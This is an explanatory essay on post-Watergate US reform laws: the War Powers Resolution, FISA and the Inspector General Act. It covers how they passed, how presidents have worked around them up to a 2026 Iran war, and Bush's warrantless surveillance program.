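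Much of the increase since October came from higher turnout, as 58 more members voted, but some opponents also switched sides. Fisher names 15 House members who voted to override after opposing both the House bill and the final text, from the New York liberal Bella Abzug to the Mississippi Republican Trent Lott. According to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2026), Speaker Carl Albert and the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action lobbied opponents such as Abzug, and eight of them switched. If five of those eight had voted no again, Nixon's veto would have stood.

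Abzug had called the bill "patently unconstitutional" in October. In November she still did not defend its contents, but argued that an override could speed up the demand for impeachment. A senator told Eagleton, "I love the Constitution, but I hate Nixon more." Ron Dellums, a California Democrat who shared Abzug's objections, voted to sustain the veto. He pointed out that Nixon would not be president forever and predicted that the law would strengthen later presidents.

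Watergate supplied the last few votes needed to override Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution, though it did not produce the resolution itself. Some of those votes came from members who thought it was a bad law. The scandal also left no time to fix the text. A chamber voting on a veto can only accept or reject the bill as it stands, and many Democrats badly wanted their first win over Nixon.

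### Surveillance and inspectors general

FISA also had roots outside the scandal. On June 19, 1972, two days after the Watergate burglary, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. United States District Court*, known as the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The government had tapped a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, with the attorney general's approval but without a warrant. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a judge's approval for surveillance of domestic threats. It expressly left open the rule for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

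That gap was a problem for the Justice Department. If agents tapped a suspected spy without a warrant, a court might later decide that they had needed one, which could ruin a prosecution or expose officials to lawsuits. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Keith* had suggested that the government could take sensitive requests to a specially designated court. FISA created such a court for foreign intelligence cases. In return for seeking its approval, officials got orders they could rely on.

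Telephone companies also wanted firmer protection than the assurances behind SHAMROCK. FISA barred lawsuits against companies for helping with a wiretap under a court order or a written certification from the attorney general.

These interests help explain who supported the bill. Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, worked with Senator Edward Kennedy on a version in 1976 that never reached a vote. Kennedy introduced a new one in May 1977 with nine co-sponsors, including the liberal Democrat Birch Bayh and the conservatives Strom Thurmond and James Eastland. Legislators and Justice Department lawyers worked out much of the text in private meetings. Their bill let the attorney general approve some surveillance without going to the court, such as taps on lines that only foreign governments used, as long as the taps were unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

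FISA passed the Senate by 95 to 1 but met more opposition in the House, which first passed it by 246 to 128 and approved the final version by only 226 to 176. A switch of 25 votes would have defeated it. On the day of that final vote, the House also approved the Ethics in Government Act, which set up the special prosecutors, by 370 to 23, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 1500*. The ethics law responded more directly to Watergate. If memories of the scandal had also been driving support for FISA, the two votes would probably have been more alike.

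The Inspector General Act had even less to do with Nixon. Agencies had long employed their own auditors and investigators. Congress gave the State Department an inspector general in 1959, and the Agriculture Department set up its own office without a statute. The first law to resemble the modern design covered the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1976 (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, 2019). The 1978 act extended a similar arrangement to 12 more agencies.

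Accounts differ on how Carter saw the inspector general law. Stuart Eizenstat, his former domestic policy adviser, said at a fortieth anniversary event that Carter saw it as an answer to Watergate, which to him meant the abuse of the IRS and the CIA as well as the burglary (Federal News Network, *Inspectors general, a good-government ‘experiment,’ celebrate 40 years of oversight*). But at the signing, Carter talked about money, saying that Americans were "fed up with the treatment of American tax money" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution).

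The choice of agencies supports what Carter said at the time. The 12 included the Small Business Administration, the Veterans' Administration and NASA, but not the Justice Department (which included the FBI), the CIA or the Treasury Department (which included the IRS). The Defense Department, whose officers had falsified the Cambodia records, only had to send Congress reports on its own audits and set up a task force to study the matter. If Congress had mainly wanted to stop another Nixon, it would hardly have left all of these out. The law's stated purposes were to promote "economy, efficiency, and effectiveness" and to prevent fraud and abuse. These aims probably made it easier to pass, because few people want to be seen defending waste.

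The executive branch also influenced the wording. In December 1977 the White House budget office proposed changes to meet agencies' objections, and *Possible Amendments to a Bill To Create Offices of Inspector General* (1977) records that GAO, Congress's auditor, agreed to all of them. Under the final act, an agency head could not block an audit or investigation, but the president could fire an inspector general at any time and only had to tell Congress why.

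### Which explanations fit the dates

All three laws had a draft or a working model at least two years before they passed. Each also had either the president's consent or the support of two thirds of each chamber, enough to override a veto. The War Powers Resolution and FISA drew votes from both parties. The other common explanations each fit only part of the period.

One reason was public anger. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the share of people who trusted the federal government to do right most of the time fell from 77 percent in 1964 to 53 percent in 1972 and 36 percent in 1974. More than half of that fall came before most voters had heard of Watergate, which points to Vietnam and the other troubles of the 1960s. Warburg (2021), in *Congressional Accountability in Shaping United States Foreign Policies 1970-2020*, also starts with the war, arguing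 that its unpopularity made congressional committees the main place where critics of the White House could be heard, and that investigative reporters gave those critics material. Anger was at its height in the autumn of 1973, when it helped Congress override Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution. By October 1978, when Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Nixon had been out of office for four years. Trust was still low, but that alone doesn't explain why members of the House voted to create a surveillance court.

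The timing of the laws mostly rules out a popular explanation, the 1974 election. Three months after Nixon resigned, Democrats gained 49 seats in the House, which gave them 291 of 435, slightly more than two thirds. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, credits the reform-minded newcomers, known as the "Watergate babies", with spurring Congress to pass several laws, including limits on war powers. But Congress had enacted the War Powers Resolution a year before they were elected, and the law against withholding funds followed in July 1974, also before the election. The new seats may well have helped pass FISA, which won its last House vote by a margin of 50.

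Congress was also rebuilding itself as an institution. Wallach (2019), in *Last Time Congress Got Its Mojo Back*, notes that in 1970 liberals in Congress were still handing power to Nixon, including authority over wages and prices that he said he did not want. "Watergate changed everything," Wallach writes. This fits the later reforms better than it fits war powers, where it overstates the case because large majorities in the House and then the Senate had passed bills before the burglary. The permanent staff of a House committee grew from 12 people to 42, and from 1975 every senator could have an aide on each of three committees. With more staff, Congress depended less on the agencies for information, which would have helped with a subject as technical as surveillance.

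Weak party unity mattered a great deal in 1973. House Republicans voted 103 to 87 against the override and Democrats voted 197 to 32 for it, so it would have failed badly without Republican votes. Both parties then had liberal and conservative wings. Javits, the main Senate sponsor, was a liberal Republican, and Sam Ervin, who led the Watergate hearings, was a conservative Democrat. Warburg counts these divisions among the causes of Congress's revival, because they gave members who disagreed with their leaders a national audience.

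In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes explain why such divisions matter. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main authors, expected members of Congress to defend Congress, and presidents to defend the presidency. Levinson and Pildes argue that politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch. A Congress controlled by the other party will check the president, while one controlled by the president's own party tends to go along.

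The War Powers Resolution largely fits this theory, since Democrats led the fight against a Republican president. The 87 Republicans fit less well, but the theory is mainly about disciplined parties, and the parties of the time were not disciplined. The laws of 1978 are harder to explain, because a Democratic Congress put limits on a Democratic president.

Congress could pass these laws partly because the president agreed to them. *What Happened to Post-Trump Reform?* (Jurecic and Kent, 2022) calls it crucial that Ford and Carter were broadly supportive and chose committed reformers for key posts such as attorney general. This cannot explain the War Powers Resolution, and it overstates Ford's support, since he vetoed a stronger Freedom of Information Act in 1974 and Congress had to override him. But Ford did support wiretap legislation in 1976, and Carter's consent was essential to FISA,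 because the final House vote was 42 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

Carter had campaigned on restoring trust in government, and neither FISA nor the Inspector General Act required him to give up much that he wanted to keep. His lawyers had helped write the surveillance law, which gave them legal certainty, and he could fire any of the new inspectors general. Earlier administrations had committed the abuses that Congress uncovered, so he had no misconduct of his own to protect.

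## How does the War Powers Resolution work, and how have presidents got round it?

The War Powers Resolution mostly sets out a procedure for presidents who send troops into combat. Because its list of permitted reasons for using force is not binding, most of the argument since 1973 has been about the 60-day limit. Congress has never amended the text, and no court has enforced it.

The resolution's biggest test came on February 28, 2026, when President Trump joined Israel in attacking Iran without asking Congress first. Jack Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, calls the attack the largest and most consequential military action without Congress's approval since the Korean War.

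### The steps

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and regularly afterwards. The clause doesn't specify which members the president has to talk to, and it carries no penalty.

The president must also send a written report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours, explaining the reasons for the action, its legal basis and how long it is likely to last. This requirement applies when the president sends forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities, sends forces equipped for combat into a foreign country, or substantially enlarges a combat force already there. Only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the 60-day clock. Presidents usually describe a report as "consistent with" the resolution and avoid naming the situation that required it, which lets their lawyers argue later that the 60-day clock was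 not running.

The 60 days run from the date the president files the report or the date it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president can't lawfully avoid the deadline by not reporting. After that, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the fighting or extended the deadline by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The deadline applies even if Congress doesn't vote. The Congressional Research Service reads the 60 days mainly as time for Congress to decide whether to approve a war.

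Scott Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, works out the dates for Iran in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step under the resolution |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The attack begins, and Trump has 48 hours to report |
| March 2 | Trump reports to Congress, and the 60 days begin |
| April 1 | Last day to introduce a bill approving the war under the resolution's fast-track rules |
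| May 1 | The 60 days end |
| May 31 | Latest possible end, if Trump had certified that withdrawal needed 30 more days |

Congress also gave itself a way to end an unauthorized war sooner, by ordering a withdrawal through a concurrent resolution under the removal clause. Fast-track rules were supposed to guarantee a vote. A committee has 15 days to send such a measure to the floor, and the chamber must vote within the next three days, unless it decides otherwise. Without these rules, the Speaker can keep a measure off the House floor, and opponents in the Senate can use the filibuster to block most measures that lack 60 of the 100 votes.

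Most military operations end long before the resolution's deadline. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) uses a New York University collection of every unclassified 48-hour report. Nearly 40 of the reports concerned hostilities that presidents described as rescues or responses to threats, and 30 of those operations ended within one or two days. The deadline matters in a handful of longer conflicts, which are usually the ones the president has the most reason to continue.

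### What *Chadha* left of the removal clause

A concurrent resolution that orders troops home changes the president's legal duties without going to the president for signature or veto. The Supreme Court found the same defect in the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so most lawyers think the removal clause is invalid too, though no court has ruled on it. The law professor Michael Glennon argues that the Court could treat war powers differently because the Constitution gives the power to declare war directly to Congress. Just Security considers such a ruling unlikely in the near future.

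The rest of the resolution doesn't depend on the removal clause. Its last substantive section keeps the other provisions in force if a court strikes one down, so the reporting duty and the 60-day limit survived *Chadha*.

Later in 1983 Congress partly repaired the damage by creating fast-track rules for joint resolutions ordering a withdrawal, but only in the Senate. In the House, these resolutions go through the normal process, which the Speaker controls. Opponents of a war therefore tend to push concurrent resolutions in the House, where they can force a vote on them, and joint resolutions, which could become law, in the Senate. Anderson explains this arrangement in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026).

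A joint resolution avoids the problem in *Chadha*, but the president can veto it. Congress intended in 1973 that a majority of each chamber could end a war it had never approved, but since 1983 this has in practice taken two thirds of each chamber. The Senate first passed a joint resolution under the new rules in December 2018, on American involvement in the war in Yemen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Both chambers passed a later version, but Trump vetoed it and Congress failed to override the veto. The coalition behind it got some limits into later defense bills, which Trump signed because he wanted the money and powers they contained.

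Before 2026 the House had passed three concurrent resolutions under the removal clause, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020. None got out of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In two cases the committee's leaders apparently decided that the fast-track rules did not apply, because the House had used a verb other than "remove".

### Ways round, from Saigon to the Caribbean

Presidents' lawyers have mostly argued that the War Powers Resolution did not apply to the operation at hand. Presidents have rarely told Congress that the resolution's 60-day limit is unconstitutional. In 1980 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that Congress could impose the limit, and in 2011 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the Obama administration was not challenging the resolution's constitutionality.

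The first of these arguments came in April 1975, when North Vietnam was overrunning the South and President Ford wanted to send troops to evacuate Americans and some Vietnamese. Antonin Scalia, who then headed the OLC and later became a Supreme Court justice, conceded that the resolution's opening list of presidential powers "would clearly prevent" the mission, since the list mentions only attacks on the United States, its territories and its forces. But another section states that the resolution is not intended to alter the president's constitutional authority, and Scalia concluded that Ford already had the authority for the evacuation. The law professor Oona Hathaway has said there is a good case that Scalia's memo was "the beginning of the end" for the resolution. That seems too hard on Scalia, because the committee that wrote the final text had already made the list non-binding.

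Another interpretation from 1975, of the undefined word "hostilities", weakened the law more. A House committee had explained in 1973 that it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and that it included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired". In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the executive branch took it to mean a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) argues that the views of the legislators who passed the law should count for more than those of the branch that tried to block it with a veto. But the legislators left their definition in a committee report, and the executive branch would have found it much harder to ignore in the law itself.

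Ronald Reagan sent more than 1,000 Marines to Lebanon on what his administration called a non-combat mission. Hostile fire killed some of them in August 1983, but the administration still seemed to deny that they had entered hostilities, which would have started the War Powers Resolution's clock. Congress then passed a law that declared the clock had started but also let Reagan continue the mission for another 18 months. Reagan signed it while questioning whether the resolution applied. The law established that Congress can decide for itself when the clock has started, and Goldsmith counts the episode as a rare victory for Congress.

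**The Tanker War, 1987–88.** During the war between Iran and Iraq, Reagan agreed to put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag to deter Iranian attacks. American and Iranian forces fought on and off for at least ten months. The administration reported the clashes to Congress one by one, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed. Each clash therefore appeared to have its own 60-day clock, and none lasted nearly that long. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing". The United States took the opposite position at the International Court of Justice, defending its use of force as a response to a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran.

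In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days during the Kosovo war. President Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that by funding the campaign, Congress had authorized it to continue. The War Powers Resolution expressly bars inferring authorization from a funding law unless that law states that it authorizes hostilities. According to Anderson, the executive branch answers that one Congress cannot bind a later one, so the rule is at most a presumption that a later funding law can overcome. This argument puts legislators in a difficult position, because few want to vote against money for troops who are already fighting. Congress has recently added language to defense bills stating that they do not authorize any war.

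In 2011, Barack Obama reported American air strikes on Libya to Congress, and they were still going on when the 60 days ran out. The OLC thought the resolution applied, but Obama adopted the view that the operation did not amount to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. He contrasted the operation with Vietnam, the kind of war Congress had mainly had in mind. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under the Democrat John Kerry, rejected this argument and approved a bill stating that the strikes were hostilities. The episode shows that the OLC's "controlling" advice does little to constrain a president who prefers another lawyer's answer.

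Obama returned to salami slicing in 2014, when he began bombing the Islamic State, a jihadist group in Iraq and Syria. His administration sent Congress a separate letter for almost every round of strikes, sometimes only days apart. It later claimed that Congress had authorized the campaign in an earlier law. Over several years, Joe Biden also treated strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria as separate conflicts. When it fought the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, his administration argued, as a 1980 OLC opinion had, that forces who fire only in self-defense have not been "introduced" into hostilities.

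**The boat strikes, 2025.** On September 2, the Trump administration began bombing boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. It reported the first strike to Congress. In November, when the 60 days were up, a senior official told the Washington Post that the strikes were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the people on the boats were too far away to endanger any American. Just Security points out that only hostilities could have required the September report, since the strikes did not involve sending troops into another country. So the administration treated the same kind of attack as hostilities in September but not in November.

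Under both the Libya and boat-strike arguments, whether there are hostilities depends on the danger to Americans. On this reading, the more a president can do with drones and long-range weapons, the less the resolution applies, however many people the weapons kill. This is quite different from how the House committee described hostilities in 1973.

### Iran in 2026

The attack on February 28 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Three days later, Anderson wrote in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (2026) that the attack pushed even the executive branch's broad view of presidential power to its limits. By early May the war had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran.

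Trump ordered a ceasefire on April 7. On April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 a destroyer disabled an Iranian ship by firing into its engine room, and Marines then seized it. By May 1, Trump had neither withdrawn the forces nor asked for the 30-day extension. He wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated", according to Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran ‘terminated,’ Trump says in War Powers letter* (2026). He also wrote that Iran remained a significant threat and that the military was still adjusting its forces in the region.

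Earlier that day a reporter had asked Trump whether he would seek Congress's approval. He replied that most people considered the requirement "totally unconstitutional", but he left this argument out of the letter. Later that day he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war."

The claim that hostilities had ended was weak on the facts. The OLC itself had called a blockade "a belligerent act" in an opinion from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On May 4 American forces guarding ships in the Strait of Hormuz shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six military speedboats. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. The resolution also covers situations in which hostilities are clearly imminent, and Trump was threatening to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran if it refused a deal.

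The administration had also taken a different position in a State Department legal statement from April 21, which 38 Democratic senators quoted in a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026). The department argued that ceasefire talks did not by themselves end a conflict, and that whether it had ended depended on what both sides intended and did. The senators noted that more than 15,000 troops, 200 aircraft and 20 warships were enforcing the blockade, and asked Trump to publish any OLC opinion supporting his claim.

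Goldsmith also thinks Trump's reading was wrong, but not absurd. A real peace followed by a withdrawal would have stopped the clock, and the earlier readings on Libya and the Tanker War gave Trump's lawyers some precedent. But Reagan reported each Tanker War clash separately. Trump sent no new reports after the ceasefire, although a 2023 law requires one after any attack involving American forces, even a defensive one. That makes it hard to see the blockade and the fighting in the strait as separate from the earlier war.

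Members of Congress had been forcing votes since the war began. The table shows the main ones from April on.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | Concurrent resolution | Failed, 213–214 |
| April 30 | Senate | Joint resolution | Failed, 47–50 |
| May 19 | Senate | Motion to take a joint resolution out of committee | Passed, 50–47 |
| June 3 | House | Concurrent resolution | Passed, 215–208 |
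| June 23 | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | Passed, 50–48 |
| June 24 | Senate | Joint resolution, procedural vote | Failed |
| July 23 | Senate | Another attempt, soon after the House had adopted a separate measure | Failed |
| September 24 | Senate | A further resolution | Failed, 49–50 |

The Senate vote of June 23 was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution under the removal clause. Four Republicans joined all but one of the Democrats. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless", according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Patricia Zengerle, Reuters, 2026).

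A White House official gave several reasons for ignoring the resolution. The most serious was that a concurrent resolution does not go to the president and so has no legal force, which is probably right after *Chadha*. The official also said that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent. Two more votes against would have defeated it in a 50–50 tie, but absences do not make a vote invalid. Finally, the official argued that there were no hostilities left to remove forces from because they had ended on April 7, a reason that held for only two weeks.

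The day after the vote, Trump complained angrily about it to Republican senators at the Capitol. The Senate then rejected a joint resolution, which would have been binding if enacted. The two Republicans who changed sides said they wanted to give the administration room to negotiate, because it had just signed a memorandum with Iran to shore up the ceasefire, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026).

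On July 7 the United States bombed Iran again after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. Trump reported the strikes to Congress in a letter dated July 10, in which he called them "defensive" and "limited" but did not rule out more. He declared the ceasefire "OVER" the same day, and three days later he announced that he was reimposing the blockade.

Just Security infers that the administration now regarded this as a new war with its own 60 days. Even then, a clock starting with the July letter would have run out around September 8. On September 24 the Senate was still voting on whether to end the war. The resolution failed by one vote, although a fourth Republican, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, now supported it, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). An absent Democrat might have produced a tie, but DeCamp (2026), in *Senate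 Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, notes that Vice President JD Vance could then have voted it down, as he had with an earlier resolution on Venezuela. The failed votes do not cancel the resolution that both chambers passed in June, but Trump has continued to ignore it.

In November voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Trump acknowledged that the war had hurt his party but said it would continue (Zengerle, *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, 2026). The new majorities will be too small to overcome a filibuster without Republican help, let alone a veto. In *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026), Anderson concludes that Democrats will have to put limits on the war into bills that Trump needs.

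The government funding bill is one such bill. ABC News reported in *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026) that by December 5, with a possible shutdown approaching, Democrats in Congress believed they finally had leverage over the war. Nicastro (2026), in *The Democrats Prepare to Cave on Iran*, thought Congress was unlikely to cut off the money that month. Congress has used this power before, when a funding cutoff stopped the bombing of Cambodia in 1973.

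### Why courts have not enforced it

Every lawsuit over the 60-day limit has failed before a judge ruled on whether the president broke the law. Some judges have said that disputes over war belong to the elected branches. Several of them said they might still decide a case if there were a "constitutional impasse", in which Congress as a whole, rather than a few members, clearly opposed what the president was doing. One judge wrote that if Congress chooses not to confront the president, it is not the courts' job to do so.

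This reason has weakened. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) the Supreme Court held that judges have a duty to decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. The concurrent resolution of June 2026 is also better evidence of an impasse than any earlier plaintiff had. Under the usual test from a 1952 case, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

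The larger obstacle now is standing, the rule that only someone with a concrete injury can bring a case. Individual members of Congress almost certainly lack it, because the Supreme Court treats a president's failure to ask for approval as an injury to Congress as a whole. Soldiers sent to fight have the best claim. Courts heard their cases during the Vietnam War, and in 1990 a judge found that a soldier deployed before the Gulf War had standing. In 2016 a judge dismissed the case of a soldier who objected to operations in Syria, but the soldier had declined to argue that the deployment put him in danger.

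Soldiers seldom sue, however, because they are now professionals with careers to lose, and the military can end a case by reassigning the person who brought it. Anderson suggests that states might sue instead. California and Virginia may have to refund tuition at their public universities when students are called up for service, and the Supreme Court has recently allowed states to sue over financial losses of this kind. The theory is clever, but nobody has tested it in a lawsuit over a war.

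Congress could also sue as an institution. In June, before the Senate vote, Anderson proposed using the concurrent resolution to authorize such a lawsuit, which Congress has never done. A case could also arise from the blockade. During the Civil War, the government seized ships and claimed them as its property, so the Supreme Court had to decide in the *Prize Cases* whether a state of war existed. At a May session for congressional staff, which Brookings summarizes in *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Finucane said that the government had so far avoided giving the courts such a case over Iran.

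The executive branch has good reason to avoid court cases over the War Powers Resolution. Its narrow readings of the law work partly because no judge has rejected them, and one clear ruling on what "hostilities" means would limit every later president.

### Is the law dead?

Trump exaggerated when he said of the resolution in early May, "It's never been used. It's never been adhered to." Congress used it over Lebanon in 1983, and presidents have generally filed the reports it requires. But the record since 1975 gives his charge a lot of support when it comes to the law's main purpose, stopping long wars that Congress has not approved. Goldsmith himself called the resolution a failure in 2022.

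In 2026 he makes a more modest case, that the resolution has had an effect at the margins of many conflicts, including this one. The administration made unusually broad claims of power, but it still wrote to Congress on the deadline and offered a reading of the statute instead of declaring the limit unconstitutional. Goldsmith presumes that it feared the reaction in Congress. The resolution also lets opponents of a war force votes that the president's party would rather avoid. He cites Matt Waxman, another law professor, who argues that the deadline and the special voting rules make it easier and less politically risky for members to organize against a war. Goldsmith writes that "politics are the only constraint" on Trump in Iran, but that law can influence politics.

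The votes on Iran support this. The best evidence, which Goldsmith himself cites, is that Susan Collins, a Maine Republican facing re-election, changed sides on April 30 explicitly because the war was about to pass the legal deadline. The war's unpopularity may have mattered more to her, but the deadline gave her a reason that did not require criticizing the war itself. The June resolution would probably never have reached the House floor without the fast-track rules, since Republican leaders had already put off a vote they seemed likely to lose.

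The resolution's effect on the fighting is harder to show. Anderson believes that presidents adjust their operations to fit their legal arguments, which he calls "conspicuous compliance", and that this restrains them a little. That may have been true of some smaller campaigns. In Iran, though, the ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline, during a costly and unpopular war, and Trump resumed bombing in July when he wanted to. So far the resolution has made him explain himself and members of Congress take a public position, but nothing suggests that it has shortened the war.

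Members of both parties introduced bills during Biden's presidency that would make the resolution harder to avoid. The bills would define "hostilities", cut the time limit to 20 days, and automatically end funding for any unauthorized operation that was not defensive. A separate law already makes it illegal for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided, so officials running such an operation would be at legal risk themselves. The House version would also make it easier to take a president to court. These changes would address most of the ways presidents have avoided the resolution since 1975, but the bills would need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Just Security, which supports the bills, accepts that Congress may not have the votes to override a veto.

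## How does the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act work, and how was it bypassed?

Unlike the War Powers Resolution, which relies on Congress to enforce it, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) relies on judges and makes breaking its rules a crime. That left presidents less room to avoid the law by reinterpreting it, so in the autumn of 2001 George W. Bush's administration disobeyed it in secret. After reporters found out, Congress changed the law to permit most of what the administration had been doing.

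### The rules of 1978

FISA mainly applies when the government wants to listen in on someone inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The government normally needs an order from the FISA Court first. The chief justice picks the court's judges, originally seven and now eleven, from sitting federal judges. They meet in secret, and usually only the government's lawyers appear before them.

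The target has to be a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power". Foreign powers include terrorist groups as well as foreign governments and political organizations. The definition of an agent is stricter for "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American corporations). A foreign visitor can qualify by working for a foreign government, but an American must knowingly take part in something like spying, sabotage or terrorism. The government also can't treat Americans as foreign agents solely because of speech or protest that the First Amendment protects. That rule would have excluded many of the people on the watch lists the Church Committee found.

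A federal officer applies for the order with the attorney general's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the officer must describe the target and swear to the facts that make the target a foreign power or its agent. The application must also state what the government hopes to learn, how long the surveillance will last, and how the agency will limit what it collects about Americans. The judge must then find probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe, that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account in question. An ordinary criminal wiretap instead requires probable cause of a crime.

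In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance immediately if the target qualifies, and apply to the court afterwards. Congress set the deadline for applying at 24 hours in 1978, and raised it to 72 hours in late 2001 and to seven days in 2008. After Congress declares war, the president can conduct surveillance without court orders for 15 days, which the drafters thought would give Congress time to amend the law.

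An official who intentionally conducts electronic surveillance without legal authority can go to prison for up to five years. Congress also declared FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance. In 1978, Congress repealed a provision of a 1968 wiretap law that had expressly left the president's constitutional powers untouched. The executive branch had relied on that provision to justify tapping phones without warrants.

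### The secret program

On October 4, 2001, Bush authorized the NSA to collect communications without going to the FISA Court. The agency monitored calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected that a participant had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages, showing who had contacted whom and when. Phone companies cooperated after receiving letters assuring them that the president had authorized the program, much as telegraph companies had relied on official assurances during SHAMROCK.

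Congress was rewriting parts of FISA that same month in the USA PATRIOT Act, so the administration could have asked for these powers. Instead, the administration asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) for an opinion. The White House had cleared only one lawyer in the office to know about the program, a deputy named John Yoo, so even the head of the office didn't know about it. In November 2001, Yoo wrote that FISA could not restrict the president's power to carry out warrantless searches for national security. He argued that Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to limit presidents, so the law should be read as a "safe harbor", a procedure they could use if they wanted to.

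The "exclusive means" clause seems clearly to be such a statement. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported that Yoo had also failed to address the 15-day rule. This was a serious omission because the rule shows that Congress had considered wartime surveillance and limited it.

Yoo left in 2003, and Jack Goldsmith took over the OLC that October. Goldsmith and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, concluded that they could not defend part of the program, later revealed to be the bulk collection of internet records. The program was due for renewal on March 11, 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify that the program was legal. On the evening of March 10, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but Comey arrived first.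 Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared the objections and that, in any case, Comey was the attorney general now.

Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. On March 12, Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately and agreed to change the program. He was running for re-election that year, and mass resignations at the Justice Department would have reminded people of the Saturday Night Massacre.

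The revolt had a limited effect. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but in July a FISA Court judge allowed it to resume under a different part of the law. The rest of the program continued under a new legal theory. Goldsmith argued that Congress had authorized it in September 2001 by approving the use of force against those responsible for the attacks, although that resolution did not mention surveillance.

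James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed the program in the New York Times on December 16, 2005. The paper had held the story for more than a year, partly at the administration's request. Bush confirmed the next day that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails, but did not mention the bulk records. Gonzales, by then attorney general, told reporters that the administration had considered asking Congress to change FISA but had heard that this would be "difficult, if not impossible". The admission was awkward because the administration was also arguing that Congress had already approved the program.

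No one involved in the warrantless surveillance was penalized under FISA, and the Justice Department prosecuted no officials for it. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the program was illegal, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. An Islamic charity did have proof, because the government had accidentally sent it a classified document. The charity won in 2010, but in 2012 another appeals court ruled that Congress had not allowed people to sue the government itself under the part of FISA the charity had used.

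### How Congress made it legal

In January 2007 the administration persuaded a FISA Court judge to approve the interception of calls and emails, and Bush let his own authorization lapse. That spring a second judge took a narrower view of what the law allowed. The administration went to Congress and complained that FISA had fallen behind technology. In 1978 the NSA picked up most foreign messages from satellites or outside the country, where FISA did not apply. By 2007 an email from Pakistan to Yemen might pass through a cable in California or sit on an American company's server, and the government might need a court order to read it.

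Congress passed the Protect America Act that August. It let the government collect, without individual court orders, the communications of people it believed to be abroad. The act expired after about six months, and in July 2008 Congress replaced it with the FISA Amendments Act, which contained Section 702. The new law also required judges to dismiss lawsuits against phone companies that had helped with the earlier program if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the companies the program was lawful. About 40 such suits were pending.

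Democrats had controlled both chambers since January 2007, so Congress was not protecting a president of its own party. Some Democrats feared looking weak on terrorism before an election. They also got some limits in return. The government now needed a court order to target an American abroad; previously, the attorney general's approval had been enough. Congress also strengthened the "exclusive means" clause by specifying that any other surveillance needed express authorization in a law, which ruled out Goldsmith's theory for the future.

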